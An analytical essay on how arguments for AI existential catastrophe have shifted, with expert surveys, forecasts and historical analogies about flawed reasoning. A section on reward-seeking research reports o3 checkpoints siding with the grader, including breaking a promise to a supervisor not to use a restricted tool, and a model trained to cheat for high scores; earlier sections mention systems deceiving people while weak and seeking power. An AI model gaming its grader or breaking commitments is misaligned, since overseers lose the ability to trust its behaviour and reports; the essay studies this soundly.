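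A new argument for catastrophe can also lower the total risk if it leads the reader to put less probability on a more dangerous scenario. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that one AI system will improve itself very quickly, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does and 1% otherwise. The total risk is about 40%. The reader then hears a good argument that progress will be slow and that people will gradually hand control to many competing systems, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the reader gives this second scenario a 15% chance and leaves the first at 80%, the total rises to nearly 42%. If the reader instead gives the second a 40% chance and lowers the first to 40%, the total falls to 24%.

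The total can fall further if supporters of each account are good at finding faults in the other. Suppose that after hearing both sides, the reader gives the fast account 30%, the slow one 10%, and the possibility that neither is right 60%. The risk is then about 17%. It would stay near 40% only if the reader thought a future neither side foresaw would be about as dangerous as the ones they described.

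## How the arguments about AI catastrophe differ and have changed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the early case for AI catastrophe in detail in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2019, Tom Adamczewski compared the arguments for working on AI risk and found that several prominent ones no longer relied on the book's central assumption, that a single AI system would suddenly become far more capable. Critics are therefore right that the case has had no standard form.

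Several steps in Bostrom's argument depended on a sudden jump in AI capability. The jump would put one system far enough ahead of its rivals to take over, and it would leave people no time to fix the system's goals by trial and error. It would also let a system behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

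Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still worried about the systems' goals. They argued that if companies used AI with the wrong values throughout the economy, human values would gradually stop mattering. They seemed to take no position on whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people care about. These arguments don't depend on a jump or a misaligned system, but Adamczewski thought the harms they describe would rarely be existential. He also found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

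Some people changed their conclusions along with their reasons. For example, someone who used to expect extinction might now expect a dangerous arms race. This makes the suspicion of motivated reasoning less convincing, because they haven't just found a new reason for an old belief. It also means that any count of the arguments for "AI catastrophe" will include some for smaller disasters.

The obvious objection to the gradual story is that people could correct the systems while they are still weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's work replied that a fault might be easy to see but hard to fix, and that a faulty system could still be useful enough to keep. He expected people to cope, but admitted that his expectation rested mostly on a general faith in humanity and that nobody had a good explanation of how they would. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with governments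 disagreeing about each one. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither commenter offered evidence of how likely they are.

Some people inside the field also thought the early case needed more work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel as a researcher who wanted the field to keep growing but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers people had committed because of them.

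### Why the arguments changed

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo once wrote that the spread of new arguments was evidence against their quality, because keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. Someone who had taken part in the early debates objected that this was unfair. Ngo agreed to rewrite the passage, and suggested three possible explanations for the change:

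- New people joined the field because of the old arguments, then came to disagree with them and developed their own.
- Some of the people who made the old arguments changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the old arguments, or their supporters had stressed some beliefs too much, so that only the emphasis changed.

He thought all three had probably played a part, and that none of them reflected badly on anyone.

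If newcomers to the field replaced the old arguments, those arguments lost the support of people who had once found them convincing enough to change careers. That is some evidence against the old arguments. The new ones have to be judged on their own merits. Their existence isn't surprising, because people who rejected the old arguments and found nothing to replace them would mostly have left the field.

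If the original supporters changed their minds, that speaks well of their honesty, but they should have become less confident when they gave up an argument. Someone who replaces a major argument with another and reports the same probability as before is justified only if the new argument is as strong as the old one. That can happen, but it would be a coincidence if it happened to many people. More likely, their confidence never depended much on either argument.

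If only the emphasis changed, the change isn't evidence for or against the conclusion, but the "new" arguments shouldn't raise anyone's confidence as if they were discoveries. Some evidence supports this explanation. Ngo's critic recalled that early writers had already worried that competition among many AI systems would end badly. A commenter on Adamczewski's work added that one early concern, whether a system that rewrites itself would keep its values, has nothing to do with sudden growth. Another thought that some people already feared misuse in 2010, but that the AI safety community didn't yet count them as members.

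Ngo thought the first two explanations were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. His critic replied that any field replaces some of its arguments, even if it is right about its subject, so only an unusual amount of change should count against it. Suppose a young field has a 60% chance of replacing its main arguments within ten years if the danger is real, and a 75% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, so seeing the arguments replaced would lower a 20% estimate that the danger is real to about 17%. If both chances are 60%, the estimate stays at 20%.

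Ngo answered that the arguments had changed more than he had realised, so he had probably overrated the original ones, and this made him slightly less confident. Both of them seem right. Changes in the arguments are weak evidence about the danger, but someone who had treated the 2014 arguments as nearly conclusive should still rate them lower.

### Five clusters of researchers

In *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, Ngo sorted the people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend:

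| Cluster | View of the danger | Central members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | Catastrophe is very likely, because capable systems will tend to seek power and deceive people | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
| Structural risk | Catastrophe is more likely than not, because of competition and interactions among many systems | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
| Constellation (named after a shared office) | More optimistic, but worried about AI that seeks power | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
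| Prosaic | Powerful AI will come soon, and experiments are a better guide than theory | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Mainstream | Misuse is usually a bigger worry than misalignment | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

Ngo thought the clusters were roughly equal in size. He warned that the division loses a lot of detail, and that people shouldn't exaggerate how much the groups differ compared with how much they agree.

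The critics' complaint best fits the MIRI and structural clusters. Researchers in both think catastrophe is more likely than not, but the two groups give different reasons. Researchers in the other three clusters differ from them mostly in how pessimistic they are and what research they think is worth doing. A critic who treats all five clusters as one will find more contradiction than there is, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and studies misuse isn't defending Yudkowsky's conclusion.

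### Ten arguments

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. The answers in the last column below are debatable, since AI Impacts doesn't sort the arguments this way.

| Argument | Main claim | Does it need AI with goals people didn't intend? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare | Yes |
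| Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate people in the same way | Probably |
| Loss of control through inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand most decisions over | Probably |
| Loss of control through speed | Events will move too fast for people to influence them | No |
| Human non-alignment | AI will help some people bring about futures that others would find catastrophic | No |
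| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | No |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they are more likely to do harm by accident | Not necessarily |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off | No |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world enormously, and large changes bring large risks | No |
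| Expert opinion | Several groups of experts and forecasters give a median risk of roughly 0.4% to 5% | Depends on their reasons |

Some of these arguments are weak because people could also make them about many technologies that turned out to be safe enough. AI Impacts notes that the argument about human non-alignment would count against anything that gives people more power, and that electricity has large impacts too.

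AI Impacts also warns that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to catastrophe in different terms. In a discussion of how to poll readers about the list, one commenter advised against asking for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the arguments aren't conditionally independent.

The poll in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested the list on the American public. In the main round, 500 people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

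That is hardly any effect. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in fifteen polls. The poll also included a control that was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. In an earlier round of 40 people, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

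Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as those about dangerous tools and human conflicts of values, raised estimates the most. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often rely on it. But only about 45 people read each argument, and the pollsters call the survey small and scrappy. It is some evidence of what persuades the public, but very little evidence of which arguments are good.

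### What surveys of experts found

The best evidence of disagreement inside the field comes from a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020 and published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

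- A single hostile system quickly takes over the world, as in *Superintelligence*.
- Many systems learn to seek influence by accident, and eventually people lose control of them.
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios." Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That is about halfway between complete agreement, which would give 0, and an even split into six camps, each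 certain of a different answer, which would give 28.

The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die). This makes their disagreement less damaging, because two people who say 10% and 40% and admit they are guessing haven't really rejected each other's reasons.

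The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they found the scenario less plausible. Suppose a researcher once gave a sudden takeover a 4% chance and all other AI catastrophes combined a 1% chance, so that the takeover made up 80% of her total. If she later raised the others to 6% and left the takeover at 4%, its share would fall to 40%.

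Clarke and colleagues advised caution in interpreting the results. The scenarios could overlap, and some respondents weren't sure whether to count a nuclear war that safe AI could have prevented. The survey also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume one.

The largest source of estimates is a survey of people who publish in the main AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports that 2,778 people took part in 2023, about 15% of those invited. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. Few of the respondents specialise in AI risk, so the survey mostly avoids the problem that doubters leave that field. But it doesn't show which arguments the respondents had in mind.

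*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people and got answers from about 10%, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 37% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own. 78% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought these risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have held both views, which is reasonable if a risk can be both real and exaggerated.

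Field divides the experts into those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent, but the division is rough. He links two beliefs whenever their correlation is at least 0.25, so many experts could hold mixed views. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that the risks were overstated, while industry professionals leaned towards agreeing, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

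Newer surveys show how much the answer depends on the question and on who is asked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, a threshold far short of extinction.

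In February 2026, by contrast, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers attending a conference on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nearly three-quarters wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. This may be another change of emphasis, but it doesn't show which danger they considered greater, because a smaller risk can deserve more money if few people work on it. A commenter also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos for the event had promoted work on preventing AI-enabled seizures of power.

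### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys can't show whether people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues provided a better test by organising discussions between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned specialists. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

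The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. So even this small drop wasn't mainly a response to the sceptics' arguments.

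Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also didn't expect very different things in the next few years. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could survive and copy themselves without human help. The researchers calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

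The two sides disagreed more about the long run:

- How long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant field.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether it would still be hard for a very advanced AI to kill everyone.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

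When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being and large falls in population, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Both groups believed that AI could eventually go badly wrong. Their medians were much closer than before, but because the question had changed, this does not mean that they agreed about extinction.

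### What the arguments share

The long-run disagreements suggest that the arguments for catastrophe share a core, in which people build very capable systems, the systems have goals that nobody intended, and people fail to correct them in time. Grace includes much of this in her outline of the basic case. In that outline, superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident, and the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.

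*Superintelligence*, Christiano's account of gradual loss of control, and most of the MIRI cluster's writing share this core. The arguments differ on speed and the number of systems, but refuting the claim about goals would weaken all of them. In the 2020 survey, the three scenarios of this kind together had a median share of 50%.

Some arguments about AI catastrophe don't depend on rogue AI. For example, AI could contribute to a war or help a small group seize power while still under human control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible. He also thinks much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer, so he would oppose some of the research that other people worried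 about AI want most.

One could widen the core to include these by saying that AI will give someone or something great power and that others will fail to stop its misuse in time. Nearly all the arguments would then fit, but people could say the same about nuclear weapons. The wider core is easier to believe because it is less specific, but it gives little support to a forecast of 50% or 90%.

So the arguments form at least two families, and the difference matters when a premise fails. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with half of that from systems that have goals of their own. If she became certain that systems would never have such goals, her estimate should fall to about 5%, or a little more if the other dangers would then have more time to occur. Her estimate should fall nearly to zero if she became certain that AI would never become very capable.

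### Systems that try to please the grader

The claim about goals used to rest largely on theory and small examples. In one example, developers rewarded a program for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Larger experiments now exist. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches models to seek reward, that is, to act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, which is whatever scores their answers, usually another program.

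The researchers taught each model what its grader wanted by training it on made-up news articles, papers and textbooks that presented the claim as fact. They didn't just put the claim in a prompt because models may not accept claims made there as true. To rule out the possibility that a model assumed its users wanted the same thing as the grader, they made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted.

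For example, programmers can build a list with a short expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. One copy learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = comprehension rate of the first copy − comprehension rate of the second copy.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership's preference instead.

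Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed near zero. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the increase only on some coding and alignment tasks.

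In one of those tasks, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its work. Whether the late version kept this promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this belief.

The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to get high scores by cheating. That model's gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

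This supports the claim that training can produce aims that developers didn't intend, and the arguments in which AI pursues whatever is easy to measure. It also weakens one of the optimists' best pieces of evidence, the good behaviour of existing models. Suppose a model with good values would pass an honesty test 95% of the time, and a model whose only aim is a good grade would pass it 90% of the time. A pass would then be very weak evidence of good values, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Matthew Barnett's point about GPT-4's decent behaviour is somewhat weaker for the same reason, though o3 is a different model and OpenAI gives its released models safety training.

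The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than it might seem. They expect training to produce strange goals that nobody can predict, but seeking good grades is a fairly predictable result of being graded. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task also has no obvious reason to take over the world. A model that sought good grades to protect some other goal from further training would be more worrying, but the definition of reward-seeking covers both cases and the experiment can't distinguish them. The experiment hardly changes the arguments about war and misuse, except that a model that follows its grader will also serve whoever controls the grader.

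### Faster AI research

The other premise that has changed a lot is that AI will soon automate AI research and so speed up progress. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its estimates in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

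The estimates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. He was forecasting when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its next update, the AI Futures Project (2026) shortened its forecasts only slightly but was more confident in its evidence.

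In November 2026, the group sharply shortened its timelines. All the forecasters behind that update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with that estimate. These are still partly forecasts, and the group could change its dates again, having moved them by years in one direction and then the other within twelve months. But part of the premise can now be measured, so it is no longer pure speculation.

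The arguments that depend on speed gain the most. If research accelerates, people will have less time to notice a fault in one generation of systems before the next one arrives. This counts against the view of Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize that repeated testing and repair will make AI safe. It also gives researchers who lost faith in the *Superintelligence* scenario some reason to reconsider it. But in Bostrom's scenario a single system jumps far enough ahead of the others to take over, and that need not happen if several companies speed up together. Scenarios in which human values fade over many decades become less relevant if the important changes happen within a few years.

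It is less clear how much this should change anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose someone accepts the median figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and ignores everything in between. If she used to think the two were equally likely, her estimate was 6%. If she now thinks rapid progress is 90% likely, it should be 9.2%. This large change in one premise raises her estimate by about three percentage points, because she still thinks a very deadly catastrophe is unlikely even with rapid progress. Some of the panel's forecasters thought so because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. Evidence that research is speeding up doesn't show whether governments would do that, although it suggests they would have less time.

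## Past theories and warnings that rested on faulty arguments

People can already check both the conclusions and the arguments of older theories and warnings, unlike those of the forecasts about AI. In three of the five cases below, the conclusion proved right although some or all of the reasoning was wrong. The fourth is a failed forecast of famine, and the fifth is a warning about nuclear weapons that is harder to judge.

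### Galileo's tides

At the end of his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo listed what he considered the three best arguments that the Earth moves round the sun. One came from the tides, and an Intellectual Mathematics podcast ranks it among his worst theories. According to Büttner's *Defeated by the tides*, Galileo and a friend had watched fresh water slosh in barges bound for Venice when the barges stopped suddenly. He thought the seas move in much the same way. The Earth's daily rotation adds to its motion round the sun on the night side and subtracts from it on the day side. Each sea basin therefore speeds up and slows down once a day, which should produce one high tide a day.

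Galileo's theory of the tides implied one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. In 1616 he wrote that Lisbon had only one, which is false, and by 1619 an English visitor had told him so. *Galileo and Buonamici on the Tides of the Sea* (Graney, 2024) reports that in 1630 he heard from a correspondent in Madrid about a navigation manual that described places in the East Indies with a single daily tide. Parts of Indonesia do have one. Yet Galileo's *Dialogue* mentions neither Lisbon nor the Indies. Several historians think he was clinging to his theory against the evidence, while Graney suspects that he forgot to include the helpful example. The example would not have saved the theory, because Galileo explained the Mediterranean's two daily tides by its length and depth, and the far larger Atlantic also has two.

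Galileo's theory of the tides fails because the sun's gravity pulls the sea and seabed around together, so the Earth's yearly motion doesn't leave the water behind. Tides occur because the moon and sun each pull slightly harder on the side of the Earth nearer to them than on the far side. Galileo had criticized Kepler for believing that the moon was involved.

Galileo's other two arguments, from the apparent backward motion of the planets and from sunspots, used separate observations, so they didn't fail when the tidal argument did. But they were less decisive than they looked. In Tycho Brahe's rival system, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless Earth, and the planets appear to move backwards in the same way. Galileo needed evidence that only a moving Earth could explain, and he relied most on the tides. *Re-examining Galileo's Theory of Tides* describes them as the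 basis on which he expected to prove the Copernican system physically.

Counting arguments would have misled people too. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli catalogued 126 arguments about the Earth's motion. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) summarises the 77 against it, along with the replies Copernicans could give. Opponents also had a good argument, which was that nearby stars should seem to shift over the year if the Earth moves. Nobody could detect a shift because the stars were too far away. James Bradley found a different yearly shift in the 1720s, which arises because the telescope moves with the Earth, and Friedrich Bessel measured the expected one in 1838. By then Newton's theory of gravity, which also explained the tides by the moon, had long since convinced most astronomers that the Earth moves.

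### Wegener's continents

In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. EBSCO's *Wegener Proposes the Theory of Continental Drift* lists four kinds of evidence that he and his South African ally Alexander du Toit used. The continents' outlines fit together, rocks and geological structures match across oceans, fossils match too, and there are traces of ancient climates in places where those climates couldn't occur now.

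These four arguments overlap a little, since anyone comparing rocks across the Atlantic has probably used the fit of the coasts to decide where to look. But they would mostly have to be wrong for different reasons. For example, a land bridge that later sank could explain why the same fossil reptile appears in Africa and South America, but not why the coastlines fit.

Wegener's account of what moved the continents was much worse. He thought the Earth's rotation pushed them towards the equator, which he called "pole-fleeing", and that the pull of the sun and moon dragged the Americas west. Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics* notes that calculations showed the force from rotation was far too small, and CUNY's *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues* reports the same for the tidal force. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys also objected that solid continents couldn't plough through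 the ocean floor without breaking up, and IASBS notes that he was correct.

Geologists met in New York in 1926 and attacked every line of Wegener's evidence for continental drift. Many of their criticisms were valid, according to Discover's *Continental Drift*, especially those of the forces he proposed. The British geologist Philip Lake had already accused Wegener of being "blind to every fact that tells against" his theory. That accusation may have been fair, but Wegener was right that the continents move.

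Wegener's case for continental drift depended less on a mechanism than his critics supposed. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes him as tentative about causes. He inferred the direction of drift from the location of mountains, which he thought lay mostly along the western and equatorial edges of continents, and only then looked for a force. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the usual story that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. She also points out that the older theories had serious problems. Geologists had explained mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but these theories ignored the heat supplied by radioactivity. The idea of sunken land bridges conflicted with the evidence that continents float on denser rock.

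Wegener welcomed surveys of Greenland's longitude that seemed to show it moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year. That measurement should have worried his supporters. The true figure is about two centimetres. In the 1960s, evidence from the sea floor showed that continents do move. Stripes of magnetised rock run in matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges because new floor forms there and spreads outwards. Jeffreys had refuted only the idea that continents plough through the ocean floor, and they don't have to, because they ride on plates that include it.

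### Chlorine and the ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. They argued that CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom, leaving the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Free oxygen atoms are common only at great heights, so the theory predicted slow losses high up, mostly in the distant future.

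The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. The next year, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, at lower altitudes than the theory had predicted.

The 1974 theory covered reactions between gases, but Solomon (1999) describes how the ozone hole depends on reactions on the surfaces of particles. In the Antarctic winter, winds isolate a mass of very cold air in which thin clouds form. Harmless chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones on the cloud particles. When sunlight returns, chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle that doesn't require free oxygen atoms.

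Some scientists at first blamed the ozone loss on winds or solar activity. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found that chlorine was responsible, and aircraft measurements showed that a reactive chlorine compound rose sharply just where ozone fell.

The steps in Molina and Rowland's argument depended on one another, so it was not a case built from scattered arguments. But people could test the steps separately, and the ones about CFCs and chlorine held up. Molina and Rowland were right largely for the reasons they gave, unlike Galileo in his argument from the tides. The omission also made their warning too mild. Critics of a forecast tend to assume that correcting its mistakes will reduce the predicted danger, and in 1984 the trend in revised estimates would have supported them.

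### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that humanity had already lost the battle to feed itself. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve whatever anyone did, including at least ten million a year in the 1970s. The first edition placed the famines in the 1970s, and the 1971 revision extended them into the 1980s.

Ehrlich, a biologist, supported this with a lot of figures:

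- The world's population was doubling every 35 years or so, when earlier doublings had taken 80 years and 200 years.
- Medicine and insecticides had cut death rates in poor countries without lowering birth rates. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954.
- More than 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children of their own.
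- Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had left the world with 2% less food per person, and the United States had sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

The first three points are mostly one argument, since each leads to a forecast of famine only if birth rates stay high. The last point assumes that farmers can't catch up. Deseret News (2026) describes similar warnings in books from 1958 and 1964, which drew on the same baby boom, falling death rates and Cold War fears. The writers' agreement added little support for the forecast, because the same mistakes about births and harvests would have misled them all.

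Both assumptions proved wrong. Birth rates fell in most of the world, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, thanks largely to new varieties. Ehrlich knew about these varieties but thought they could gain a decade or two at best. He also wrote that he saw no sign that poor countries were moving to smaller families. His book gives the doubling time of Costa Rica's population as 17 years in 1966 and 19 in the figures for 1970. That is slight evidence, and he warned readers against making too much of short-term changes, but Costa Rican families were getting smaller.

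The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that great famines, those that kill more than 100,000 people, caused fewer than 9 million deaths from 1970 to 2022. Ehrlich had expected more people than that to starve in a single year. The comparison is a little unfair, because he included people who died of disease after long-term malnutrition had weakened them, and famine counts leave out most of those deaths. A better test is his claim that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The rate fell from roughly 12 per thousand in 1970 to about 9 in 1990.

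The famines that did happen often had other causes. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes most modern ones to war and the abuse of political power. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, food prices soared even though food per person had not fallen, apparently because floods led people to expect a shortage and panic-buy. The World Peace Foundation warns that famine deaths have risen again in recent years. That is a reason for concern about wars and governments, but it doesn't make a forecast for the 1970s correct.

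### Russell and the bomb

Three days after Hiroshima was destroyed, Bertrand Russell was writing an article about the new weapon. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, concluded that either war or civilisation had to end, and that ending war required an international authority with sole control of such bombs. In a 1950 essay, which UnHerd (2021) revisits, he predicted that by 2000, barring something nobody could foresee, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed after enormous loss of life, or one government would control all the major weapons.

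None of these happened, so the dated forecast was wrong. But in *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) thought it practically certain that a scientific civilisation would not last long among separately armed nations, though with luck it might get through the next ten years or even the next hundred. Peace up to now can't refute that claim because its timing is so loose, but for the same reason we can infer much less from it about any particular decade.

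Russell's argument was also a chain of claims: armed nations will sooner or later fight a great war, such a war will destroy civilisation, and only a world authority can prevent it. In his BBC talk *Man's Peril*, Russell (1954) cited scientific and military authorities. They were well qualified to judge what hydrogen bombs could do, but few people doubted that part of the argument. For the claim about world government, he could later quote Harold Macmillan, who as Britain's defence minister told Parliament in 1955 that an international authority with real power over weapons was the only way out in the long run. Macmillan was hardly a natural ally, but he had no special knowledge of what rival governments would do over fifty years.

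The weak point in Russell's argument is the claim that nuclear war would come "sooner or later". If the chance of war stays at 1% a year, war is almost certain eventually. But suppose the chance starts at 1% and falls each year to 5% below the previous year's level, because governments install hotlines, sign treaties and learn from their scares. The chance that war ever comes is then only about 18%. Russell's conclusion holds only if the yearly chance stays well above zero unless there is a world government, and he had little evidence that it would.

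The risk may still have been large. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been lucky as well as wise. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) quotes him and compares the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets, which most players survive. Suppose someone in 1950 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 76 years without one is 47% at the higher risk and 93% at the lower, so by 2026 that person should still give the higher figure a probability of about one in three.

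### Signs visible in advance

The table compares three features that people could see at the time and that might have separated the right conclusions from the wrong ones.

| Case | A prediction people could check | A known process | Support from outsiders | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galileo | One high tide a day: mostly false | Water sloshes in a moving vessel | Little for the tidal argument | Right |
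| Wegener | Greenland moves metres a year: false | None that was strong enough | Some geologists, especially in the southern hemisphere | Right |
| Ozone | Reactive chlorine in the stratosphere: true | Reactions tested in laboratories | Scientists with no stake in CFCs | Right |
| Ehrlich | Famines on a vast scale in the 1970s: false | Compound growth | Other writers using similar figures | Wrong |
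| Russell | Russia will soon build a bomb: true | Nuclear explosions | Military men and a defence minister | Wrong by 2000, otherwise open |

Neither a known process nor a successful prediction reliably shows that a theory or warning is right. Wegener was right about continental drift although he had no adequate process to explain it, while Ehrlich based his failed forecast of mass famine on compound growth, which was well understood. Galileo wrongly dismissed the moon's influence on the tides because he preferred a known process. Russell's prediction of a Soviet atomic bomb came true in 1949, although General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected the Russians to need until at least 1965. That was good evidence of Russell's judgement about physics and spying, but much weaker evidence of his judgement about world government.

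The ozone warning did well on all three, so it is reasonable to give such a case more credit than the others. Wegener's four kinds of evidence were also a better reason for confidence than Ehrlich's many figures, because they didn't all depend on the same one or two assumptions.

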